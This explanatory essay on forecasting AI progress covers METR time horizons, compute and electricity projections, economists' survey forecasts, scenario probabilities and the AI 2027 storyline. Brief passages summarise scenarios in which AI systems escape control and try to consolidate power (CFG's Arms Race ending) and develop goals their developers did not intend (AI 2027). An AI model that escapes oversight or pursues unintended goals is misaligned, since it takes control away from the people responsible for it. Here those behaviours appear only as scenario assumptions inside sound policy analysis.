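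Progress Stalls already looked doubtful in the month it was published. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The Government Office for Science uses the same figure. It is well above the plateau of 7.1 hours, and above the three growing curves, which all give about 6.5 hours for that month. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so this measurement alone could not rule out a plateau.

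The November measurement is harder to reconcile with a plateau. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, nearly four times the plateau level and 55% above the accelerating curve. AI progress could still stall later, as Hobbs and colleagues allow, but it didn't stall at its 2025 level.

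The 55% gap is weaker evidence that progress is accelerating, because METR had changed its tasks again. Measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the January set, so the November update used longer and harder tasks. The January change alone had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, as much as the gap itself. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates, which makes comparisons between dates even less precise.

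Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the trend used for comparison. METR's full series, which begins in 2019, has a doubling time of 196 days, close to the seven months that Hobbs and colleagues used. Since 2023, the doubling time on the January tasks has been 131 days. Continuing that faster trend from GPT-5 would give about 40 hours by November 2026. The measured 27 hours is longer than in the OECD's accelerating scenario but shorter than the recent METR trend would give.

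The curves can also start from the latest measurement, 27 hours in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. With that as the initial doubling time, constant growth reaches the OECD's cut-off in spring 2028, accelerating growth in January 2028, and slowing growth by mid-2029. All three would appear as "more than 1 month" in a table for 2030. Anyone updating the OECD scenarios will need either a measure that still works for longer tasks or a different way to distinguish the scenarios.

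### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Hobbs and colleagues suggest AI's growing contribution to AI research as one possible cause of the speedup in the Progress Accelerates scenario. Some evidence for this appeared in November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to *Mother Jones*' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In the OECD's accelerating curve, the doubling time does not fall to half its starting value until July 2028. If METR's estimate is right and also applies to time horizons, the acceleration is well ahead of that schedule.

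Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The curve assumes that each improvement brings the next one sooner, which could happen if AI is speeding up its own development, but progress should slow when spending slows if money is responsible.

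### From test results to real work

An employer could not necessarily hand over 27-hour jobs to an AI with a time horizon of 27 hours, because METR's main task set consists of self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. The human times also come from people new to each problem, and someone who already knows the project would usually be faster. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests mark it.

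Data from AI companies show how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The 50% time horizon for this work is therefore around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure. Naam calculates 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

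Part of the gap comes from how each organisation measures human time. Naam notes that experts in a particular field may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of a factor of three or four. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's data predicted.

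The gap is probably widest where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included asking models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. A safety planner can reasonably use METR's numbers to project what AI might do in software or cyberattacks, where success is often easy to verify. Figures from actual claims would be a much better guide to what AI might do in an insurer's claims department.

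### How many AI systems could run at once

Time horizons describe one system, but deployment also depends on how many are running. The simplest way to project that number is an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

N = C × s ÷ c

Here N is the number of systems running at once, C is the total computing power available, s is the share of C that companies use to run models rather than train or test them, and c is the computing power each system needs. Climate analysts break down carbon emissions in a similar way with the Kaya identity.

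Suppose the world's AI chips can carry out 3 × 10²¹ useful operations per second, companies use 40% of that capacity to run models, and a typical model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token, or fragment of text. At roughly two operations per parameter and 50 tokens per second, each system needs 10¹³ operations per second. Then N = 3 × 10²¹ × 0.4 ÷ 10¹³, or 120 million systems. These inputs are invented, but they show how much each driver matters.

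| Driver | Pessimistic value | Systems running | Optimistic value | Systems running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available compute (operations per second) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 60 million | 6 × 10²¹ | 240 million |
| Share used for running models | 20% | 60 million | 60% | 180 million |
| Compute per system (operations per second) | 5 × 10¹³ | 24 million | 2 × 10¹² | 600 million |
| All three together | As above | 6 million | As above | 1.8 billion |

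The most optimistic result is 300 times the most pessimistic one. Compute per system accounts for a factor of 25, more than the other two drivers combined. It is also hard to project because developers make models more efficient but then use much of the saved compute for larger models or longer reasoning. If total compute tripled every year and compute per system doubled, the number of systems would grow 1.5-fold a year. After five years there would be about 8 times as many systems, compared with 243 times if compute per system had stayed the same.

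The drivers also influence one another. When AI becomes cheaper to run, customers may use so much more of it that companies shift chips from training to running models. Changing one driver at a time, as in the table, misses such effects. Scenario writers should therefore give values for all three drivers and explain why those values are plausible together.

The identity gives the number of systems that the hardware could support, which may be far more than people want to use, as in the earlier case of capable but little-used AI. For safety planning, it also helps to split N by user and by degree of supervision, because a regulator can't decide where to send inspectors from the total alone. If AI companies kept three-quarters of the 120 million systems for their own research, 30 million would remain for everyone else. If people reviewed the work of 90% of those, 3 million would be working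 unsupervised outside the companies.

### CFG's compute curves

CFG projects a related quantity, the amount of computation used in the largest training run completed each year, for each of its five scenarios. This covers the training of a single model, so it doesn't show how many models are running. CFG starts from 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 3, which it treats as the largest run of 2024. It gives each scenario an annual growth factor, from 2.5 for Plateau to 3.5 for Take-off, and a slowdown factor that reduces growth over time as power, chips and data become harder to obtain.

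If the slowdown factor d multiplies the growth factor g every year from the second year on, the largest run after k years is

4.6 × 10²⁶ × gᵏ × d^(k(k − 1)/2).

The table applies this rule up to 2030, leaving out CFG's adjustments for particular events.

| Scenario | Growth factor | Slowdown factor | 2030 without slowdown | 2030 with slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
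| Big AI | 3 | 0.8 | 3.4 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | 0.85 | 5.4 × 10²⁹ | 4.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | 0.875 | 5.4 × 10²⁹ | 7.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Take-off | 3.5 | 0.9 | 8.5 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

The largest run in Take-off is more than 300 times the size of the one in Plateau, but would be only about 8 times the size without the slowdown. The slowdown factors therefore produce more of the difference between the scenarios than the growth factors do. In Plateau, each year's largest run after 2027 is smaller than the previous year's, which fits the ending in which companies stop training new large models in 2028.

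CFG uses 10²⁹ operations as an approximate ceiling for 2030, following the research group Epoch AI. Every scenario would exceed this ceiling without a slowdown, but only Take-off exceeds it with one, by less than a factor of two. CFG also adjusts the curves for events in the stories. For example, a major AI incident slows growth in Diplomacy from 2028, and an invasion of Taiwan slows it in one ending of Arms Race. In another ending, AI systems that have escaped control speed up growth in 2031 and 2032 as they try to consolidate power.

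For its second set of numbers, CFG projects how well AI can do AI research, using scores on METR's RE-Bench test. A score of 1 matches a strong human reference solution, and the best score in 2024 was 0.75. The projected scores rise by about 0.05 to 0.1 at a time in the slower scenarios and by 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones, until the test stops being informative at about 1.7.

In both cases CFG wrote the stories first and chose numbers to match. The curves help readers compare scenarios, which CFG considers their main value, but they can't show that a story is plausible. A planner who wanted to test Diplomacy, for instance, would have to ask separately whether a serious incident would slow investment, because CFG assumed that it would when choosing the numbers for the curve.

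### Electricity as a limit

Electricity limits how much computing power can grow. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run of 2030 could need about 6 gigawatts, compared with around 20 gigawatts for all American data centres at the time of the estimate. They also cite an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection that data centres will account for 20% of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies up to 2030.

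The IEA's report *Energy and AI* (2025) has four cases for electricity use by the world's data centres, including those that do not run AI. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, around 1.5% of global electricity consumption. In the Base Case, this rises to about 945 TWh in 2030 and 1,200 TWh in 2035.

| IEA case | Main assumptions | Consumption in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, with fewer delays in supply chains and grid connections | About 1,700 TWh |
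| Base | Current regulations and industry projections | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for digital services as in the Base Case, but more efficient hardware, software and buildings | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains | About 700 TWh |

The highest case is only 2.4 times the lowest, a far narrower range than in the compute curves or the worked example. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, and data centres also do a lot of ordinary computing, which varies less between the cases.

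Even if projections of electricity use fall within a narrow range, AI deployment could vary widely, because efficiency can change the number of systems per kilowatt-hour many times over. For example, the High Efficiency Case uses about a fifth less electricity than the Base Case but provides the same services. It holds demand fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that cheaper computing leads people to use more of it. If they did, electricity consumption could end up close to the Base Case with considerably more AI in use.

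### GATE: letting the drivers interact

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) calculates how some of these drivers affect one another instead of setting each by hand. It is an integrated assessment model, a type economists use to link the economy and the climate. It has three connected parts. In the first, investment pays for chips and for research that improves hardware and software, which together determine "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In the second, larger training runs let AI perform a larger share of the economy's tasks, while the compute left for running models determines how much work AI does on them. In the third, workers, AI and capital produce output, some of which pays for the next round of investment.

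This creates a feedback loop in which more investment leads to more automation, which raises output and makes further investment affordable. With its default settings, GATE projects spending on AI far above actual levels in 2025 and economic growth well above any rate on record. Most economists expect much smaller effects.

The result depends heavily on how easily plentiful AI work can make up for tasks that only people can do. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that all tasks matter equally, that AI performs a share f of them in unlimited quantities, and that all workers move to the remaining tasks. Ignoring capital, and with σ below 1, output is multiplied by

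(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

If σ is 0.5, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 4, and automating 90% multiplies it by 100. If σ is 0.2, the same changes multiply output by only 2.4 and 18. In both cases, the tasks that still need people limit the output of the whole economy. This calculation is much simpler than GATE, but it shows why two people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree widely about growth.

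GATE's results also depend on how much effective compute full automation requires. If it requires much more than the default, large effects arrive later and each dollar of early investment earns less. The projected investment boom also depends on how investors behave. In the basic version, they foresee the returns to automation, so they spend heavily before those returns arrive. Real investors are much less certain, which may explain part of the gap between the model and actual spending.

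For safety planning, GATE's most important assumption is that businesses use AI for a task as soon as it is capable enough and there is compute to run it. The basic model has no delay for liability law, professional rules or public distrust. A user can slow automation by raising the amount of compute it requires, but that also makes AI less capable in the model, so GATE still leaves out the case where AI is capable but few businesses use it.

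## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

A compute curve for Take-off or a time horizon for Progress Stalls does not show how likely that scenario is. A regulator deciding how much to spend on preparing for it would want to know whether its probability is closer to 1% or 40%. Climate scientists debated in *Nature* in 2001 whether scenario writers should assign probabilities, and the teams that write AI scenarios still disagree about it.

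### The dispute in *Nature*

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. It picked four "marker" scenarios as illustrations but described them as no more or less likely than the rest.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that anyone who wants to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. He reasoned that how much to spend on avoiding a harm depends partly on its probability, and that officials will make up their own probabilities if experts don't supply them. The officials' estimates would be worse because, as the IPCC (2007) later summarised the argument, experts have established techniques for controlling the biases in such judgements.

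Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from frequencies in repeated measurements. But emissions depend on what societies choose to do, and the 21st century will happen only once, so there is no frequency to measure.

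Events soon supported Schneider's second premise. In July 2001, climate modellers who needed a probability distribution for future warming treated 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely because the IPCC had not weighted them. Equal weights make the probability of an outcome depend on how many scenarios the writers happened to produce, so they are not neutral. A reader who weighted the five British AI scenarios equally would put the chance of a capability score of 3 or more in 2030 at 60%, because three of the five score that high. Adding two more versions of Slow Burn, which scores below 3, would cut that to 43%.

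The third premise is weaker. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) point out in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that experts routinely underestimate uncertainty, and that decision makers tend to believe whichever expert probabilities suit their values and priorities. An official who would have invented a convenient number can therefore look for an expert who provides one. But published numbers can at least be challenged. This was roughly the reasoning behind the IPCC's *Building Experience with Subjective Methods*, which asked authors to state subjective judgements explicitly so that nobody would confuse them with well-established findings.

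The argument from frequencies would also rule out probabilities for elections and wars that will happen only once, yet forecasters regularly give them, and researchers can score them over hundreds of such questions. The argument from choice is better, but it covers less than Grubler and Nakicenovic wanted. A minister can't sensibly assign a probability to her own next decision, but she can estimate what foreign governments and AI companies will do. A "policy off" set like the British one already excludes most of the user's own choices, so the argument applies less to it.

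By 2004 Nakicenovic had joined Lempert in a more moderate position. They accepted probabilities for physical quantities such as climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which researchers can estimate by comparing models with temperature records since 1856. They were much more doubtful about probabilities for economic and technological drivers, which change over time and depend on one another. Lempert and colleagues also distinguished two uses of a probability. An analyst can use one to state a fact about the world, such as that a sensitivity of 4.5 °C is less likely than one of 2.5 °C, or to summarise an analysis, for example by saying that policy A beats policy B under any distribution that puts enough weight on high sensitivity. The second use does not require believing any particular distribution, and some decision rules need no probabilities at all. They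 saw a danger that readers would mistake a number used to summarise an analysis for a true likelihood.

In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) considered the question unsettled and said the answer depended on the purpose and timescale of the analysis. They saw promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) asked experts how likely the scenarios were, which the IPCC had declined to say, and found that the experts did not consider them equally likely.

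### Probabilities for AI scenarios

The British, OECD and CFG scenario sets follow the IPCC's example and carry no probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a German guide for European decision makers, does assign probabilities to its three projections for the 36 months to 2029: Plateau (5%), Continued Pace (50%) and Accelerated Pace (45%).

The projections differ only in how fast AI capabilities improve, and the institute treats policy and adoption as consequences of that speed. It defines the three projections so that exactly one will come closest to what happens. Its staff track four drivers: new model architectures, AI agents, the automation of research and development, and robotics. They give Plateau only 5% because all four are advancing and the largest American cloud companies are investing more than $600 billion in 2026. They give Accelerated Pace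 45%, based on AI company leaders' timelines and early signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Continued Pace extrapolates current trends.

These reasons support the ranking better than they support the exact figures. The institute publishes no rule for turning its signals into percentages, so a reader can't tell why the evidence supports 45% rather than 30%. The company leaders also have a commercial interest in short timelines. But outsiders can find these weaknesses because the institute has published its numbers and reasons, which they couldn't do with an official's private guess.

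Most of the institute's advice depends little on the exact probabilities. Of its 33 recommended measures, it calls 20 worth taking under any projection. It labels another eight "95%", because they suit both faster projections, and five "45%", because they suit only Accelerated Pace. Moving 20 percentage points from Accelerated to Continued Pace would therefore change the label on only those last five, which include emergency fiscal plans and preparations for mass job losses. Whether to take those five also depends on what preparation costs and how much harm it would prevent.

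### What economists expect from rapid AI progress

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected probabilities and conditional forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 401 members of the American public and 38 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region.

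Respondents considered three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can review scientific literature as well as a good PhD student and handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs and help run laboratories, while robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
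- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and operates robots in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could supply it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios did not cover adoption, and respondents had to consider for themselves how regulation or social norms might delay it. They estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match for 2030.

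The table gives the average probabilities and the median forecasts for mid-century. Labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% in early 2025.

| Group | Slow / moderate / rapid | Annual GDP growth, 2045–49: overall forecast | If rapid | Participation in 2050: overall forecast | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% / 47% / 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
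| AI experts | 38% / 62% for moderate and rapid together | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45% / 42% / 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 41% / 41% / 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

For 2030, the economists forecast annual growth of 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario. They forecast participation of 61% overall and about 59% in the rapid scenario. The reason they gave most often for expecting modest growth despite such capable AI was that adoption would be slow and uneven, as it was with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

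The economists were much less certain than the medians alone suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports that their 80% interval for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 45.5% to 61%. At the low end, tens of millions of Americans would have left the workforce. The interval for growth ran from 1% to 7%.

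The probabilities may already be out of date. METR's 27-hour time horizon in November 2026 is longer than the one-day jobs in the slow scenario, although test tasks are tidier than freelance work. A related panel in February 2026 also gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this survey's respondents did, but made similar economic forecasts.

### Do the forecasts add up?

For one person's expected values (probability-weighted averages), the law of total probability requires the overall forecast to equal the conditional forecasts weighted by the scenarios' probabilities:

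E(X) = P(slow) × E(X | slow) + P(moderate) × E(X | moderate) + P(rapid) × E(X | rapid).

Weighting the economists' figures for GDP growth in 2030 by the probability of each scenario gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%, almost exactly their overall forecast of 2.5%. The match is less close for other outcomes.

| Economists' forecast for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted sum | Stated overall forecast |
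|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Share of working hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

These gaps don't prove that anyone reasoned badly, because the forecasts are medians and the law applies to expected values. Someone who gives an 86% chance to 2% growth and a 14% chance to 10% growth has an expected value of 3.12% but a median of 2%, because the unlikely boom doesn't affect the median.

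Taking medians across a group creates a further gap. Suppose three economists all expect 2% growth without rapid progress, and each one's forecasts are perfectly consistent:

| Economist | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Overall expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| B | 50% | 4% | 3.0% |
| C | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Group median | 20% | 4% | 2.8% |

Combining the group's median probability with its median conditional forecasts gives 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4%, not 2.8%. The medians in the bottom row come from different people, so nobody in the group holds that combination of views.

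Some respondents were probably inconsistent. Karger and colleagues checked the answers and invited people to correct contradictions. Even so, when they fitted probability distributions to the economists' forecasts, 11% to 21% of the fits were incoherent, depending on the question, either because the economist's beliefs conflicted or because the fitted curve was a poor match.

A planner should run the calculation separately for each forecaster before combining the results. If only the published medians are available, the planner should treat a gap of half a percentage point as unremarkable.

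### Whether rapid progress comes, or what it would do

Economists may disagree about growth because they expect different AI or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagree mainly about the AI. Karger and colleagues divided the variance in the forecasts between these two sources and concluded that economists disagree mainly about the effects.

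They first fitted a distribution to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts and pooled the results. The total variance then splits into the average variance within scenarios and the variance between the scenarios' averages:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | S)] + Var(E[X | S]).

Each part splits again into individual forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters.

| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
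|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario: individual uncertainty | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Within a scenario: disagreement | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Between scenarios: individual uncertainty | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Between scenarios: disagreement | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about how fast AI will progress, shown in the last row, accounts for very little of the spread in economists' forecasts. Disagreement about what happens within a scenario is more than 50 times as large for growth and nearly 200 times as large for participation, and individual uncertainty is larger still. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about what AI of a given capability would do to the economy.

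One weakness of the analysis is that it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because the survey asked for percentile ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. Economists differ most about capability across these two merged scenarios, with the middle half giving the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. A rough calculation suggests that the merger matters little for growth. Moving 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate raises expected growth in 2030 by about 0.43 × 0.6 = 0.26 points. This 0.26-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for all the disagreement within scenarios.

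A harder problem is that two economists may interpret "rapid" differently. If one pictures superb software but clumsy robots and the other pictures superb versions of both, the method counts their disagreement about capability as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because the economists whose written explanations departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

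The finding concerns growth, jobs, incomes and wealth, and might not hold for cyberattacks or loss of control. Where it holds, a single "rapid AI" scenario is not enough to test a plan. A ministry would need at least one version in which participation falls to 45% and another in which it stays near 60%.

### "If we observe" and "if we bring about"

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would cause about 10 million of the job losses by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They multiply the 4.2-point gap in labor force participation between the slow scenario (59.2%) and the rapid one (55.0%) by some 270 million adults, which gives about 11 million before rounding. But they warn that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from those with slow progress in other ways too, so the gap isn't purely an effect of AI.

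The same problem is worse for policies. A conditional forecast estimates what to expect if we observe X, but a government choosing a policy needs to know what would happen if it brought X about. These differ whenever something else influences both the policy and the outcome.

Suppose a government may pass a law requiring licences for the most powerful AI models. There is a 30% chance that AI becomes highly dangerous. The law has an 80% chance of passing if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The law cuts the chance of a serious incident from 50% to 30% if AI is dangerous, and from 10% to 6% if it isn't. Although the law helps in both cases, a serious incident is more likely overall when the law has passed (about 21%) than when it hasn't (about 14%), because the law is more likely to pass when AI is dangerous.

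| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident if we *observe* this | 21% | 14% |
| Chance of an incident if we *bring this about* | 13% | 22% |

Incidents are more common in worlds with the law because governments mostly pass it when AI is dangerous. Of the worlds with the law, 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63% have dangerous AI, so the chance of an incident is 0.63 × 30% + 0.37 × 6% = 21%. Passing the law doesn't make AI more dangerous, so if a government passes it regardless, the chance of dangerous AI stays at 30% and the chance of an incident is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 6% = 13%. Statisticians write the observed 21% as P(incident | law) and the causal 13% as P(incident | do(law)). An official who used the top row to decide would reject a law that cuts the risk by two-fifths.

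Karger and colleagues dealt with this by asking respondents to judge each policy without considering the circumstances that might lead to its adoption. Many respondents thought rapid AI progress would make measures such as a universal basic income more likely, so without this instruction they might have blamed the basic income for job losses caused by the AI that had prompted it. Economists who followed the instruction still expected a basic income to lower participation by 2 percentage points in 2030.

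Another solution is to ask forecasters about the policy within each scenario. In the licensing example, a forecaster who is told that AI is dangerous will put the chance of incidents at 30% with the law and 50% without it, which are the causal figures. This works only if the scenario specifies everything important that influences both the law and the incidents. A scenario that specifies capability but omits another influence, such as a recent scare, could still produce misleading figures.

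### Detail makes a story less likely and more convincing

A scenario cannot be more probable than any of its parts, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), and the last factor is at most 1. People often judge otherwise, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario required an invasion as well as a suspension.

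The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine. AI storylines have the same appeal. Suppose a writer describes four events, and a reader gives each the following probability if the earlier ones have happened:

| Event | Probability given the events before it | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| An American company automates most of its AI research by 2028 | 40% | 40% |
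| The US government takes control of its best model | 30% | 12% |
| A rival state steals the model | 40% | 4.8% |
| The two governments sign a treaty by 2030 | 20% | 1% |

A reader who reaches the treaty may well find it more believable than before, because the theft explains why the two governments negotiated. Yet the full story has only a 1% chance of happening. A treaty by any route is at least that likely and could be much more so, since governments might also sign one after an accident or an election. AI 2027 has many more dated events than this story, so a low probability for its whole storyline is not a flaw, but readers need to avoid treating its vividness as evidence that the events will happen.

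For the same reason, no one can usefully estimate how likely Slow Burn is until someone says which real futures would count as it. They could use ranges, as in the insurance example, such as capability and adoption scores of 1 or 2 at the end of 2030. Or they could count every future that is closer to Slow Burn than to any other scenario in the set, as Karger and colleagues and the appliedAI Institute do with their own scenarios.

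Matching each outcome to the nearest scenario makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but each probability depends on which other scenarios are offered. If Karger and colleagues had added a "very rapid" scenario, it would have taken some of the 14% from "rapid" without anyone changing their mind about AI. So the economists' 14% and the institute's 45% for Accelerated Pace don't show a threefold disagreement. The two groups also answered different questions, since the economists judged a level of capability at the end of 2030 that includes highly skilled robots, while the institute judged the speed of progress up to 2029.

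Even carefully defined scenarios can be hard to tell apart, and two careful readers could disagree in 2029 about which one had come true. The appliedAI Institute expects more than 50,000 humanoid robots a year by 2028 under Continued Pace, but it also lists 50,000 commercial deployments as a trigger for raising the probability of Accelerated Pace. Another trigger would be reports from several AI companies that AI writes most of their research code, although the institute already cites reports that AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

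The Government Office for Science could avoid most of these difficulties by attaching probabilities to its axes but not to its stories. Forecasters could estimate the chance that capability in 2030 is rated 1–2, 3–4 or 5, and then the chance of low adoption at each level. Those categories don't overlap, and a panel could score the forecasts in 2030. The forecasts would also include a probability for capable but little-used AI, which none of the five stories describes.

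## Single detailed storylines and recommended futures

A team can describe one future in detail, month by month, with dates, figures and named actors, instead of giving five scenarios only a few pages each. Such a storyline covers a tiny part of what might happen, but it can follow long chains of cause and effect, and readers can check it against the news as its dates pass.

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, has published the two best-known AI scenarios of this kind. It offered AI 2027 (April 2025) as a forecast and AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026) as a recommendation. In Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

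### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to AI 2027

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described the next five years of AI one year at a time. He had meant to continue to artificial general intelligence and beyond, but he writes in his introduction to AI 2027 (by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues) that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

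Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* has aged well. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date could take the 2021 post for a somewhat garbled history of the years since. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post appeared. He left in 2024 and started the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, AI 2027. Alexander helped write that sequel, so he is not a neutral judge. One good result is also weak evidence for a method, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers rarely return to the posts that turned out wrong.

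### How the team wrote AI 2027

For the period up to the end of 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They also wrote supporting forecasts of compute, security, AI goals, when coding would be automated and how fast progress would be after that. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies, and hundreds of people reviewed the text.

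AI 2027 was written one period at a time, so the events of each period had to follow from those before it. In the scenario, for example, China steals an American model in February 2027. The model is worth stealing because it can triple the speed of its developer's algorithmic research, and the company's defences can stop criminal gangs but not a state. The theft narrows the American lead, so later in the year the people in charge are reluctant to slow down. A scenario that only gives scores for capability and security in 2030 cannot show this sequence.

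Choosing the most likely event at every step can make a scenario too uneventful, as Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026). If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely event will produce three years in which nothing extraordinary happens. But the chance of at least one extraordinary event in 36 months is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or 67%. *AI 2027* therefore includes some unlikely events on purpose, and Lifland thinks it should have included more. It also includes specific guesses about things its authors knew little about. Lifland recalls giving the goals that the AI systems develop in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The full story, like any detailed story, is far less likely than its individual parts.

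The supporting models had less influence on the story than many readers assumed. Lifland told AXRP that the compute forecast went almost directly into the text. The team finished the timeline model later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the model mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2027 when the work began in 2024. By publication, his median had moved later, and Lifland's was around 2031. They could still call 2027 one of the most likely single years, because a year can be more likely than any other even when all later years together have a probability above 50%.

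### The story and its two endings

The main company in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American developer that focuses on AI for AI research. In early 2026, its models let it improve algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it could without them. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power, so overall progress would be 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 times as fast.

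In March 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Each model then speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. This acceleration is the story's boldest assumption, and *AI 2027* estimates that progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than it depicts. It also assumes that China stays only months behind, and that training gives the AI systems goals their developers did not intend.

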